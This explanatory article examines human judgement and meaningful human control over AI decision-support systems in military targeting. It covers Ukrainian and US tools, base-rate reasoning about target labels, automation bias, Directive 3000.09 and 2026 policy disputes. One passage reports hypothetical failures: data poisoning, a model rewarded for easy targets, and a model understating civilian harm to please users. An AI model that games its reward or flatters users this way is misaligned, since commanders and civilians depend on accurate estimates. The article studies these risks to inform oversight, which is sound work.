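# Human judgement and meaningful human control in AI decision support for soldiers

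## What decision-support tools do and what a soldier must judge

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives information or a recommendation to a person, who makes the decision. Armed forces have had such software for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that uses an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it can fly. A programmer writes the formula, and the same input always yields the same output. Newer systems rely on machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in large collections of examples. They can pick out a vehicle in drone video or rank a list of suspects, tasks for which nobody has a formula. However, even specialists often struggle to trace why these systems produced a particular output.

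Soldiers now use AI decision-support systems when they decide whether to attack someone. A human still pulls the trigger or signs the order, but lawyers, officers and researchers disagree about whether that person is also exercising judgement, and about what would count as judgement. US policy on autonomy in weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard that varies with the weapon and the situation. Others demand "meaningful human control", which means that people must have enough information, time and power over a system for its effects to result from their own decisions. Its supporters have not agreed on exactly what this requires.

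### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares these weapons with decision-support systems. Much of the comparison concerns how an error leads to a death. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system has no effect until a person believes the output and acts on it.

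The safeguards for an autonomous weapon are mostly limits on the types of target, the area and the length of the mission, plus a way to switch it off. Decision support relies instead on a user who can challenge, correct or ignore a wrong output, and this ability is much harder to inspect than a geographical limit.

The same equipment can fall into either category. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the category depends on configuration, orders and command arrangements as well as on the machine. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the word "support" because it is the common term, but they do not assume that the software supports anybody, since in some uses it appears to diminish the human role.

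Military writers often describe the human role by its place in a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must act before force is used. With a human on the loop, the system can fire by itself while a person supervises, perhaps with a few seconds to veto. Decision support, by definition, has a human in the loop. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that this person may be "ornamental rather than meaningful". A person can be in the loop without being able to judge well.

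### From a label on a screen to a list of targets

The simplest tools serve the operator, the person who uses the software directly, such as a gunner, a pilot or a targeting analyst. The Australian Army Research Centre describes "vision AI" as software that detects, tracks and labels items on a screen. It draws a box round an object and adds a word such as "building", "vehicle" or "person" if the object is in its digital library. If the library has no entry for a crutch, the software will leave a crutch unlabelled or label it as something else.

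*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) describes Athena AI, an Australian product, as a leading example of a decision-support tool. The researchers showed officer cadets imitations of Athena AI's labels. Boshuijzen-van Burken told Riotact (2023), a Canberra news site, that such tools can also mark things a soldier must not attack, such as anything bearing a red cross or red crescent. A company sheet from Athena AI (2023) lists Australian Army headquarters and the army's Dismounted Combat Program among its key customers, which is evidence of interest in 2023 but does not establish that soldiers carry the product today. Some neighbouring products are still in development. *Autonomous uncrewed ground vehicle trials completed in Australia by BAE Systems* (Taylor, 2026) reports on a prototype robot vehicle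 whose optional gun turret automatically detects and classifies targets.

The soldier-level tools with the clearest record of daily use in 2026 are Ukrainian. Delta began as a digital map that volunteers built for troops in the Donbas. It has since grown into a family of applications around that map, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*. Each enemy object on the map carries a classification, an image and a note of its source, so that a user can contact the person who reported it. In August 2025 Ukraine's defence minister ordered Delta's use at all levels of the armed forces, as Janes reported. By December it had more than 200,000 registered users, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Ministry* (2025). Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, which has an interest in reporting large figures, says in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets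 hit* (2026) that users now add over 8 million objects a month and that the system carries more than 75,000 video streams a day. A built-in AI platform, Avengers, automatically detects enemy objects in those streams.

Kropyva, which first spread among artillery units, is a more traditional tool. A soldier enters the target's coordinates, the battery's position and the weather into a tablet, and the program calculates the direction and distance of fire, according to Militarnyi's *Volunteers to provide 100 Kropyva command and control systems*. The calculation does not determine whether the target is lawful. Delta and Kropyva, which share data, were among the three most-used systems in a defence-ministry survey of around 10,000 service members, summarised by Ukraine's Arms Monitor. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports, citing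 a defence source, that Britain may use the Ukrainian data for decision support and for identifying targets.

At headquarters, software can nominate targets. In Blanchard and Bruun's outline of the method, a program searches recorded data for people whose pattern of life correlates with that of people already under suspicion, and puts them on a list. Maven in the United States and Lavender and Gospel in Israel are the best-known headquarters systems. The commander, the person with authority to approve an attack, may never see the raw output behind a nomination. A gunner who doubts the word "rifle" can look at the figure on the screen, but a commander who doubts a name on a list can't check the correlation by eye and depends on whatever evidence the staff can bring.

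### One strike, step by step

For their New York Times article *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, Méheut and Konovalova (2026) watched Delta in use in an underground command post. Coloured frames appeared over live drone video: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces, and orange where friend and foe were hard to tell apart. Then a frame turned red around a Russian soldier sprinting along a tree line. Armies divide what happens next into different stages, which overlap and repeat in practice, but a single decision to attack has roughly seven steps.

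1. **Find.** A person or a sensor notices something. Here the software did it, with the red frame.
2. **Identify.** Someone settles what the thing is: a soldier, a farmer, a soldier with his hands up. Classification software enters here. An orange frame at least marks the doubt.
3. **Verify.** Someone checks the identification against other evidence, such as a second camera, a radio intercept or the scout who made the report. Delta can help, because its markers carry their sources. A second screen that repeats the first screen's label is no check at all.
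4. **Weigh harm.** Who else is within reach of the blast, and is the target worth it? Software can map critical infrastructure near the target and estimate the damage.
5. **Approve.** The person with authority says yes or no. A tool can rank the options beforehand, which affects what that person looks at first.
6. **Strike.** Someone picks a weapon and aims it. Kropyva's calculations belong here. At the command post a duty officer logged the soldier's coordinates, a marker appeared on the map of every unit nearby, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air.
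7. **Assess.** The first drone missed. The officer passed the strike location and the video to drone teams from two other units so that they could try again. Software can also help to estimate the damage after a hit.

Most of the legal and moral judgement lies in verifying, weighing harm and approving, the steps least visible in the newspaper account. They may well have happened, and they need not take long when the target is an enemy soldier on an open front line. But a faster system leaves less time for them. A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that the time from a unit's report to the first artillery round had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five.

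*Borrow What Works*, an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes the handoffs that take up time in the US Army. A sensor reports upward, an intelligence section validates the report, a headquarters sets its priority, and another cell assigns the weapon. The essay argues for Delta's shorter path because each handoff adds delay and can lose context. It is right about the delay, but each handoff also lets one more person examine the evidence. Whether a shorter path loses that scrutiny depends on what the remaining people have time to check.

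### The rules, and a gunner who must apply them

This invented case is adapted from the briefing that Dobos and colleagues gave their cadets. A gunner in a protected shelter uses a screen and a remotely controlled gun to cover a patrol on foot. Fighters and civilians move through the area, and some of the civilians carry weapons. A person comes out of a building and walks towards the patrol. The software draws a box round something in the person's hands and labels it "rifle".

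International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs what the gunner may do. Three of its rules matter most here.

- Distinction: soldiers may direct attacks only at combatants, at civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, and at military objectives.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
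- Precautions in attack: they must do what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. That can mean waiting, choosing another weapon or calling the attack off.

Soldiers must also follow the rules of engagement, a military's own orders on when its members may use force, which are often stricter than the law. The gunner's orders permit fire only after positive identification of hostile intent. Even a correct "rifle" label is not enough, because a man may carry a rifle to guard his goats.

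The label therefore helps somewhat with one part of one rule, distinction. It doesn't show who is standing behind the figure or whether the gunner could wait another ten seconds. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a legal paper, argues that AI will make some of the "relatively indeterminate" elements in these rules more objective. That is plausible for some elements, since software can count the people in a courtyard better than a tired soldier can. But deciding whether harm is "excessive" means comparing lives with military gain, and a better count improves only the estimate of lives.

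### What a judgement consistent with law and values could mean

Armed forces commonly promise that their people will use AI in keeping with both law and values. According to a summary by The Cove (2026), an Australian Army site, Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 lists lawfulness and adherence to values-based principles as separate requirements. So a lawful decision can apparently still fall short of the promise. How it could fall short depends on what the promise means, and it can be read in at least three ways.

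On the outcome reading, the decision must be one that the law and the orders allow. A gunner who fires passes if the figure is raising the rifle at the patrol and fails if the figure is holding a camera. Dobos and colleagues score their cadets this way, which has the advantage that an observer can check the answer. But a gunner who fires at every box labelled "rifle" will sometimes be right by luck.

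On the reasons reading, whether a person has exercised judgement depends on how they reached the decision. If one gunner fires because a figure has levelled a weapon at the patrol and nobody is behind him, and another fires the same shot because the box appeared, only the first has judged. But reasons are hard to observe, and people do not always report their own accurately. A gunner can also weigh everything properly and still kill a man after mistaking his tripod for a weapon.

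Another reading, restraint, concerns cases where the law permits force but does not require it. In a variation on the example, the figure is an enemy soldier in uniform, walking away with his rifle slung, and the gunner's orders allow fire on any enemy combatant. The law does not protect him merely because he is no threat at this moment. A gunner who lets him go shows a restraint that many soldiers would recognise as a value, but also accepts a risk on behalf of the next patrol the man meets. Software can label a rifle or an enemy, but it is hard to imagine a label for someone the gunner could choose to leave alone.

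People who argue about decision support often mean different things by a better decision. A more accurate label should produce better outcomes if soldiers use it sensibly, but it may not improve the reasons behind their decisions, and could make those reasons worse if soldiers stop checking for themselves.

### What the label is worth

Suppose that 5% of the people who pass the gunner's camera carry rifles. Suppose that the software flags 90% of the rifles, and that it also wrongly flags 10% of the people who are carrying something else. These numbers are invented. For 1,000 people they give:

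| | Flagged "rifle" | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a rifle | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not carrying a rifle | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 people with a flag, 45 have a rifle, so the chance that a flagged person is armed is about 32%. Many people expect something near 90%, because they confuse how often the software flags a person with a rifle with how often a flagged person has one. The second rate depends on how common rifles are, which statisticians call the base rate. Unarmed people outnumber armed ones by nineteen to one here, so a low error rate among unarmed people produces more flags than a high detection rate among armed people.

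The flag is still useful because it raises the chance that this person is armed from one in twenty to nearly one in three. The absence of a flag is also informative, since only 5 of the 860 unflagged people, or about 0.6%, are armed.

If the same software is used where 30% of people carry rifles, a "rifle" flag is right about 79% of the time. If the share stays at the original 5% but the false alarm rate falls from 10% to 1%, the flag is right about 83% of the time. Under the gunner's orders, hostile intent also matters. At the original rates, if one in four armed people in the area has hostile intent and no unarmed person does, a flag alone means roughly an 8% chance of hostile intent. The rest of the evidence needed for a positive identification has to come from what the gunner sees the figure do.

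Published claims about real systems seldom include enough information for this calculation. UNITED24 Media's *AI-Powered Battle Network* reported a statement by Ukraine's then defence minister that automatic detection in Delta identifies 70% of unique enemy equipment units in an average of 2.2 seconds. The 70% corresponds to the 90% in the example. To calculate how often a flag is right, one also needs the rate of false alarms and the share of objects in view that are enemy equipment.

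To use the label well, the gunner would need to know roughly how many people in the area carry rifles, and how often the software misses rifles or raises false alarms in these conditions. The error rates have to come from tests that resemble the actual place because, as Blanchard and Bruun point out, AI systems are prone to fail in environments different from those they were designed for. A false-alarm rate measured on a sunny range is a poor guide to the rate at dusk, in rain and through a long lens. The gunner would also need to know which labels are in the software's library. If "rifle" is its only label for a long thin object, the label shows only that the software has detected a long thin object.

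It would also help the gunner to know how far the label is separate evidence, since the software and the gunner are looking at the same picture. A blurred shape can lead both to the same mistake, in which case their agreement is little more than one opinion. Nor does a box that stays on the screen for five seconds count as several independent sightings. A call from the patrol is stronger evidence because they can see the figure from another side. Lastly, the gunner needs to know what else there is to do. A 32% chance of a rifle is a poor reason to shoot when the gunner could zoom in and warn the patrol instead.

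### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong guidance. For example, the gunner sees "rifle", stops examining the figure and fires at one of the 95 people who had no rifle. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, the gunner watches the boxes instead of the picture, and someone carrying one of the five unflagged rifles gets within range of the patrol.

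Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault. A person rejects an algorithm's advice even when it is as good as or better than the alternative, perhaps after seeing the algorithm make one silly mistake. It can also kill people. In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

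Calibrated reliance means following a tool when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong. A single mistake does not show whether a person relies on a tool too much, too little or appropriately. If a tool is right 99 times in 100, a soldier who follows it the one time it is wrong has made an error, but may still have relied on it appropriately. A gunner who refuses to shoot on the basis of a label that is right a third of the time is not showing algorithm aversion. Diagnosing over-reliance or under-reliance requires knowing how reliable the tool was in those conditions and what other evidence the person had.

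The gunner will find it hard to learn on the job how much to trust the software. After holding fire, the gunner may never find out whether the figure had a rifle, and after firing, the answer may come late or from people with reasons to distort it. A gunner can therefore develop strong feelings about the software from experience while knowing very little about how often it is wrong.

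## The view that appropriate human judgement is enough

The US Department of Defense has never defined its standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as a fixed amount of information, time or control. British policy similarly asks for "context-appropriate human involvement". Defenders of this approach accept that a gunner can misread a scene or trust a wrong label. They would respond by testing the equipment, training the gunner and holding people responsible for what they do with it. They see no need for a single form of control for every weapon.

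### The case for a flexible standard

The first argument is about responsibility. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". On this view, a commander who approves a strike on a house that the software mislabelled can't defend himself by pointing to the label. The law of war already requires him to take feasible precautions, and the software changes his evidence but not that duty. A supporter could add that a separate rule on human control might weaken the duty, because a commander who had followed its steps could claim to have done enough.

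Weapons and situations also vary. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations explained that the phrase about appropriate human judgement was deliberately flexible, since the right level of judgement changes with the environment. It also depends on the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail.

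Suppose that twenty missiles will reach a warship within a minute. If a sailor must approve each interception separately, he has three seconds for each, which is too short to learn much beyond what the radar has already shown him. The captain made the important judgement earlier, when he switched the defences to automatic in waters with no civilian traffic. The same setting would be indefensible for a gun that covers a crowded market. A single control rule for both cases would either leave the ship undefended or permit far too much in the market.

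A fixed rule could also forbid weapons that people can use lawfully. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s. According to Just Security, it was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, because nobody picks the individual radar. But an air-defence radar is usually a clear military objective, and attacking one far from civilians need not break any targeting rules. A requirement that a person select every target would rule out the Harpy even for such an attack. US policy has no such requirement. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision of the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

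The obvious objection is that a commander can call almost anything appropriate. Just Security confirms that the US phrase has no formal or agreed definition, but finds "meaningful human control" equally ambiguous. That shared ambiguity is a weak defence of the US standard. A stronger one is that the standard comes with specific duties, and an inspector can check whether someone has carried them out.

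### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in 2012, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* recounts. Its purpose was to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time. The department revised the directive in 2023 largely because it must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Horowitz called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense.

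The central requirement of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to *allow* commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement. A weapon can meet this requirement even if a tired operator exercises no judgement, so the directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

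The detailed design rules deal mostly with what the operator can see and do. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, for example from a screen that shows which actions they perform and which the system performs. The system must report its status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the system's technology and data sources. The system must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else stop or request more input.

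Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. They must look for unanticipated behaviour and, after a software change, check that safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. This would matter to the gunner, since the same "rifle" flag is right far more often where rifles are common. The department asks that the weapon do its job while keeping unintended engagements at an acceptable level, rather than at the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing.

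The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgement with the system. Commanders and operators must both understand what the system can and can't do autonomously.

Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Three officials decide each time: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary responsible for research (at the first review) or for acquisition (at the second). At the first review they verify that the design makes appropriate judgement possible, and at the second that the interface, doctrine and training have been shown to allow it. Both include a legal review. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets later change substantially, the weapon needs new approval.

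The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, requires notification of such waivers.

Many systems never reach the senior officials at all:

| System | Who selects the target | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
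| Decision-support software that is not part of a weapon system | A person, with the software's advice | No | No |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | The operator | Yes | No |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends a crewed ship or base against incoming missiles | The system | Yes | No |
| Most other autonomous weapons | The system | Yes | Yes, twice |

The second row depends on what it means for an operator to select a target. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a whole type of tank is too broad. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, aerial reconnaissance finds a tank formation, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged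 to the formation. Somebody exercised judgement about the formation, but it no longer exists, so the drones would have to work out which tanks the decision still covers.

### Software that only recommends

The department wrote the directive to stop weapons from attacking unintended targets. Software that only recommends can't attack anything, and the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". A stand-alone program that ranks targets at headquarters is therefore exempt from the senior review and the rules on interfaces, testing and operator training.

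Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this a critical gap in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They reject the presumption that a human decision at the end preserves human judgement, because the software has already structured the choice. In their example, a system presents a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks one. When new intelligence indicates that the target is preparing to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already in position. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and updates its estimate of harm. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer can then weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians.

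These people are exercising judgement, and the memo presents the scene as an example of ordinary use. But the target, the list of options and the estimate of harm all came from the same software. If the software relies on an old map that shows a clinic as a warehouse, all three can be wrong together, and weighing the options against the estimated harm will not reveal the error.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe several ways such software could go wrong. An enemy might corrupt the training data or feed the system false sensor readings. Developers might accidentally reward a model for choosing targets that are easy to confirm over more valuable ones. A model might play down civilian harm because that is what its users want to hear. Staff who regularly defer to the software may lose the skill to make the assessment themselves. The technical failures have appeared in experiments with advanced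 AI models, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways claim they could plausibly affect military systems. Their memo gives no failure rates for systems in use, so it is better support for testing than for any estimate of the danger.

Their main proposal is to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting process. The system would keep readable records of its reasoning, and lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare".

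The best reply starts from the breadth of decision support, which includes the fuel calculator and Kropyva's artillery calculations as well as a program that nominates people for attack. If three senior officials had to approve each tool, harmless ones would wait for months, and software that changes every few weeks might never leave review. Some of the directive's safeguards, such as ending an engagement that strays outside an area, make little sense for software that doesn't engage targets. Although the directive excludes decision support, the law of war and the rules of engagement still bind anyone who acts on a recommendation. The department's 2020 ethical principles for AI also require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in all uses of AI, not only in weapons.

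This is a good argument against sending every program through senior review, but it is less convincing as a case that existing principles are enough, because principles help only if project teams follow them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers the GAO's October 2026 report. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's six tenets for responsible AI, which grew out of the ethical principles. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten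 posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, the GAO's Alissa Czyz pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and lack the standing of a department instruction, which is roughly what critics of the gap would expect.

However, the gap is narrower than the memo implies. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators" or for prioritising targets that an operator has selected, so it covers recommendations that a weapon system itself produces. It does not cover software that is separate from any weapon, which includes much of what headquarters use.

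CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a different extension. It would count software as an autonomous weapon system if the software can select and engage targets through the weapons it commands without further human intervention. The paper supports faster adoption of autonomy and argues that the present focus on drones and munitions misses the software that directs them. But a program that recommends a strike and waits for approval would fall outside this definition, so the proposal would not close the gap that concerns Rosen and Anderson-Samways.

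### The dispute over the rules in 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy intended to make the armed forces "AI-first". The strategy also called for contracts that let the department put a supplier's AI to "any lawful use". This provision follows from the view that responsibility belongs to the chain of command. Under that view, the law and military orders set the limits on use, and the supplier adds none of its own.

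Anthropic wanted to keep barring the department from using its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable. The dispute became public in February and continued into March. The department labelled Anthropic a national security threat and still excludes it from its AI plans, according to *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The department instead uses models from Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

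Much of the public argument was about weapons that act without an operator, but Claude's reported role in targeting was decision support. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note reports that it was integrated into Maven, the headquarters system that US forces used in the Iran war. Even the strictest ban on fully autonomous weapons would have allowed a person to approve targets that Claude had helped to find.

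On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The memorandum gives some support to both sides. CSIS highlights its provisions on accountability at every level of command and on "controllability", the ability to monitor an AI system's results and correct them. Those provisions apply to AI systems as well as munitions, and could justify wider coverage. But the memorandum also aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and DefenseScoop reports that it reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration.

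A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that results from the recommendations of decision-support systems (Gallego, 2026). He also asked who would work on reducing civilian harm from such systems and from autonomous weapons. He was also concerned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing an accident, so that an ally would withdraw American access to its bases or airspace. He requested answers by 26 June. NOTUS reported the week after he sent the letter that he had not yet heard back.

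The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The revised directive was still unreleased in late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, and no public version appears to have followed by early December. The 2023 text therefore remains the public standard, and nobody outside the government can say how the revision treats human judgement or whether it covers decision support.

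Plans for the weapons themselves have moved faster. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the services' drone programmes. Its organisers aim for a first operational capability by 1 October 2027, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Officials still use the old language. "We have to have appropriate human judgment at every level. Period," the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told a Wall Street Journal conference. He also said that the military relied less on AI to develop targets than on intelligence reports, satellite imagery and other human-led work. Outsiders can't easily check that claim. Michael's "every level" is also hard to reconcile with American conduct at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in September. US and Russian diplomats there removed a requirement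 for human review of AI-identified targets, according to IANS's account of Washington Post reporting.

Congress may write the standard into law. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS. This would extend the phrase from weapons to planning, where decision support is used. But the bill does not explain what such judgement involves, so the phrase would remain vague while applying to more activities. Other provisions would bar AI from deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon, and require the department to report incidents with autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. The Senate committee also wants a command for robotic and autonomous systems, which the House version lacks, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon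 Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

Horowitz, now out of government, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the rewriting of the directive, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress "could make a difference" with a law on the human role in decisions to use force.

The bill has not passed. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that in mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, with little time left before Democrats take over both chambers. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate committee, expects Congress to settle the bill together with the defence spending bill, according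 to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

### British policy and the Political Declaration

The United Kingdom wrote its general rules for AI rather than for weapons. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision, or limits that people set before the weapon operates. The ministry's wider ethical principles, which include human responsibility and an adequate understanding of the system, apply to AI throughout defence. The policy therefore covers a British program that only recommends targets, even if it has no connection to a weapon. However, "context-appropriate" is as open to interpretation as the American phrase, so someone still has to decide what each context requires.

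The United States took a similarly broad approach abroad in 2023, when it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states, including Britain, have endorsed the declaration, which is not legally binding. It covers military AI in general, and under it states should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The American government has thus made a political commitment to training for decision support, although Directive 3000.09 requires such training only for weapons.

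### What the standard asks of the gunner

How the directive applies to the gunner who sees the word "rifle" on a screen depends largely on whether the labelling software is part of the remotely controlled gun. If it is, the combined system is probably a semi-autonomous weapon, because it cues a possible target and leaves the selection to the gunner. A US service would then have to certify the gunner's training, test the system in realistic conditions and provide a screen that makes the division of work between gunner and system clear. If the label appears on a separate tablet, the directive may not apply to the tablet at all.

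In both cases the gunner must take appropriate care and obey the law and the rules of engagement. With the invented numbers used earlier, a flag alone meant about an 8% chance of hostile intent. While the flagged person is just walking towards the patrol, appropriate judgement would therefore include looking harder and warning the soldiers. If the person raises a rifle and aims it at the patrol, the gunner may have a second to act, and firing at once could be just as appropriate. The standard does not set a minimum time or require a second source for every label.

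The commander has to exercise judgement too, much of it before the patrol leaves. The commander has to decide whether the software is suitable for a place where many civilians carry weapons, and whether the gunner knows how often it raises false alarms. If a commander sends out a gunner who believes the software is always right when it reports a rifle, a mistaken shot is partly the commander's failure.

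The standard is hardest to apply after such a shot. Suppose the gunner kills a man who was holding a tripod. Investigators can find out whether the training took place and whether anyone tested the software at dusk. They can ask what the gunner saw and how long he looked. But if he looked for four seconds, they have no agreed measure of whether that was enough. They would have to judge it from the circumstances, already knowing that he was wrong.

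## The view that meaningful human control must cover decision support

Supporters of meaningful human control want armed forces to settle, before anyone shoots, whether four seconds is enough time for a gunner to decide. They think a person makes the decision to use force only if they have enough information, enough time and real power over the system. The demand first concerned weapons that attack by themselves, but some supporters now apply it to software that only recommends, because they think a person can approve a strike without really making the decision.

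### How the phrase spread

In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons, called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The group was mainly concerned with autonomous weapons, but the word "meaningful" also excluded perfunctory human control, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that the group's distinction between meaningful and perfunctory control applies just as much to decision support.

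Governments began to discuss autonomous weapons at the UN in 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The phrase "meaningful human control" suited these talks because it had no agreed definition. A government that wanted a ban could take it to require a person to choose every target, while one with automatic missile defences could take it to require only an officer to switch them on. Both could support the phrase, and few diplomats want to argue against meaningful control.

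The disagreement came back when diplomats tried to write rules. By 2025 their working phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked states whether this wording allowed people to sometimes exercise control indirectly, before a system selects and engages a target. He also asked which features of the context should determine how much control was necessary, and when. The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves much the same questions open. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists a side event at the September 2026 talks whose title referred to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

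### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account is Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It starts from a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper applies this idea to a whole "decision-making system", which can include several people as well as the software and the weapon, and sets two conditions for meaningful human control.

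The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. One way to check this is to imagine a relevant fact changing and ask whether the system's behaviour would change with it.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. They only need to be in a position to understand these things, so a commander can't escape responsibility by not reading a test report.

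For the gunner, the relevant reasons include whether the figure is about to attack, whether anyone is standing behind the figure and whether the figure is trying to surrender. Suppose the gunner habitually fires whenever the box reads "rifle". If the man lets the rifle hang from its sling and raises his hands, the box still reads "rifle" and the gunner still fires. Tracking has failed, even though a human aimed the gun and pulled the trigger, because the surrender should have stopped the shot and didn't. Tracking can also fail with a conscientious gunner, who may never see a child standing two metres away if the software zooms in on every object it labels.

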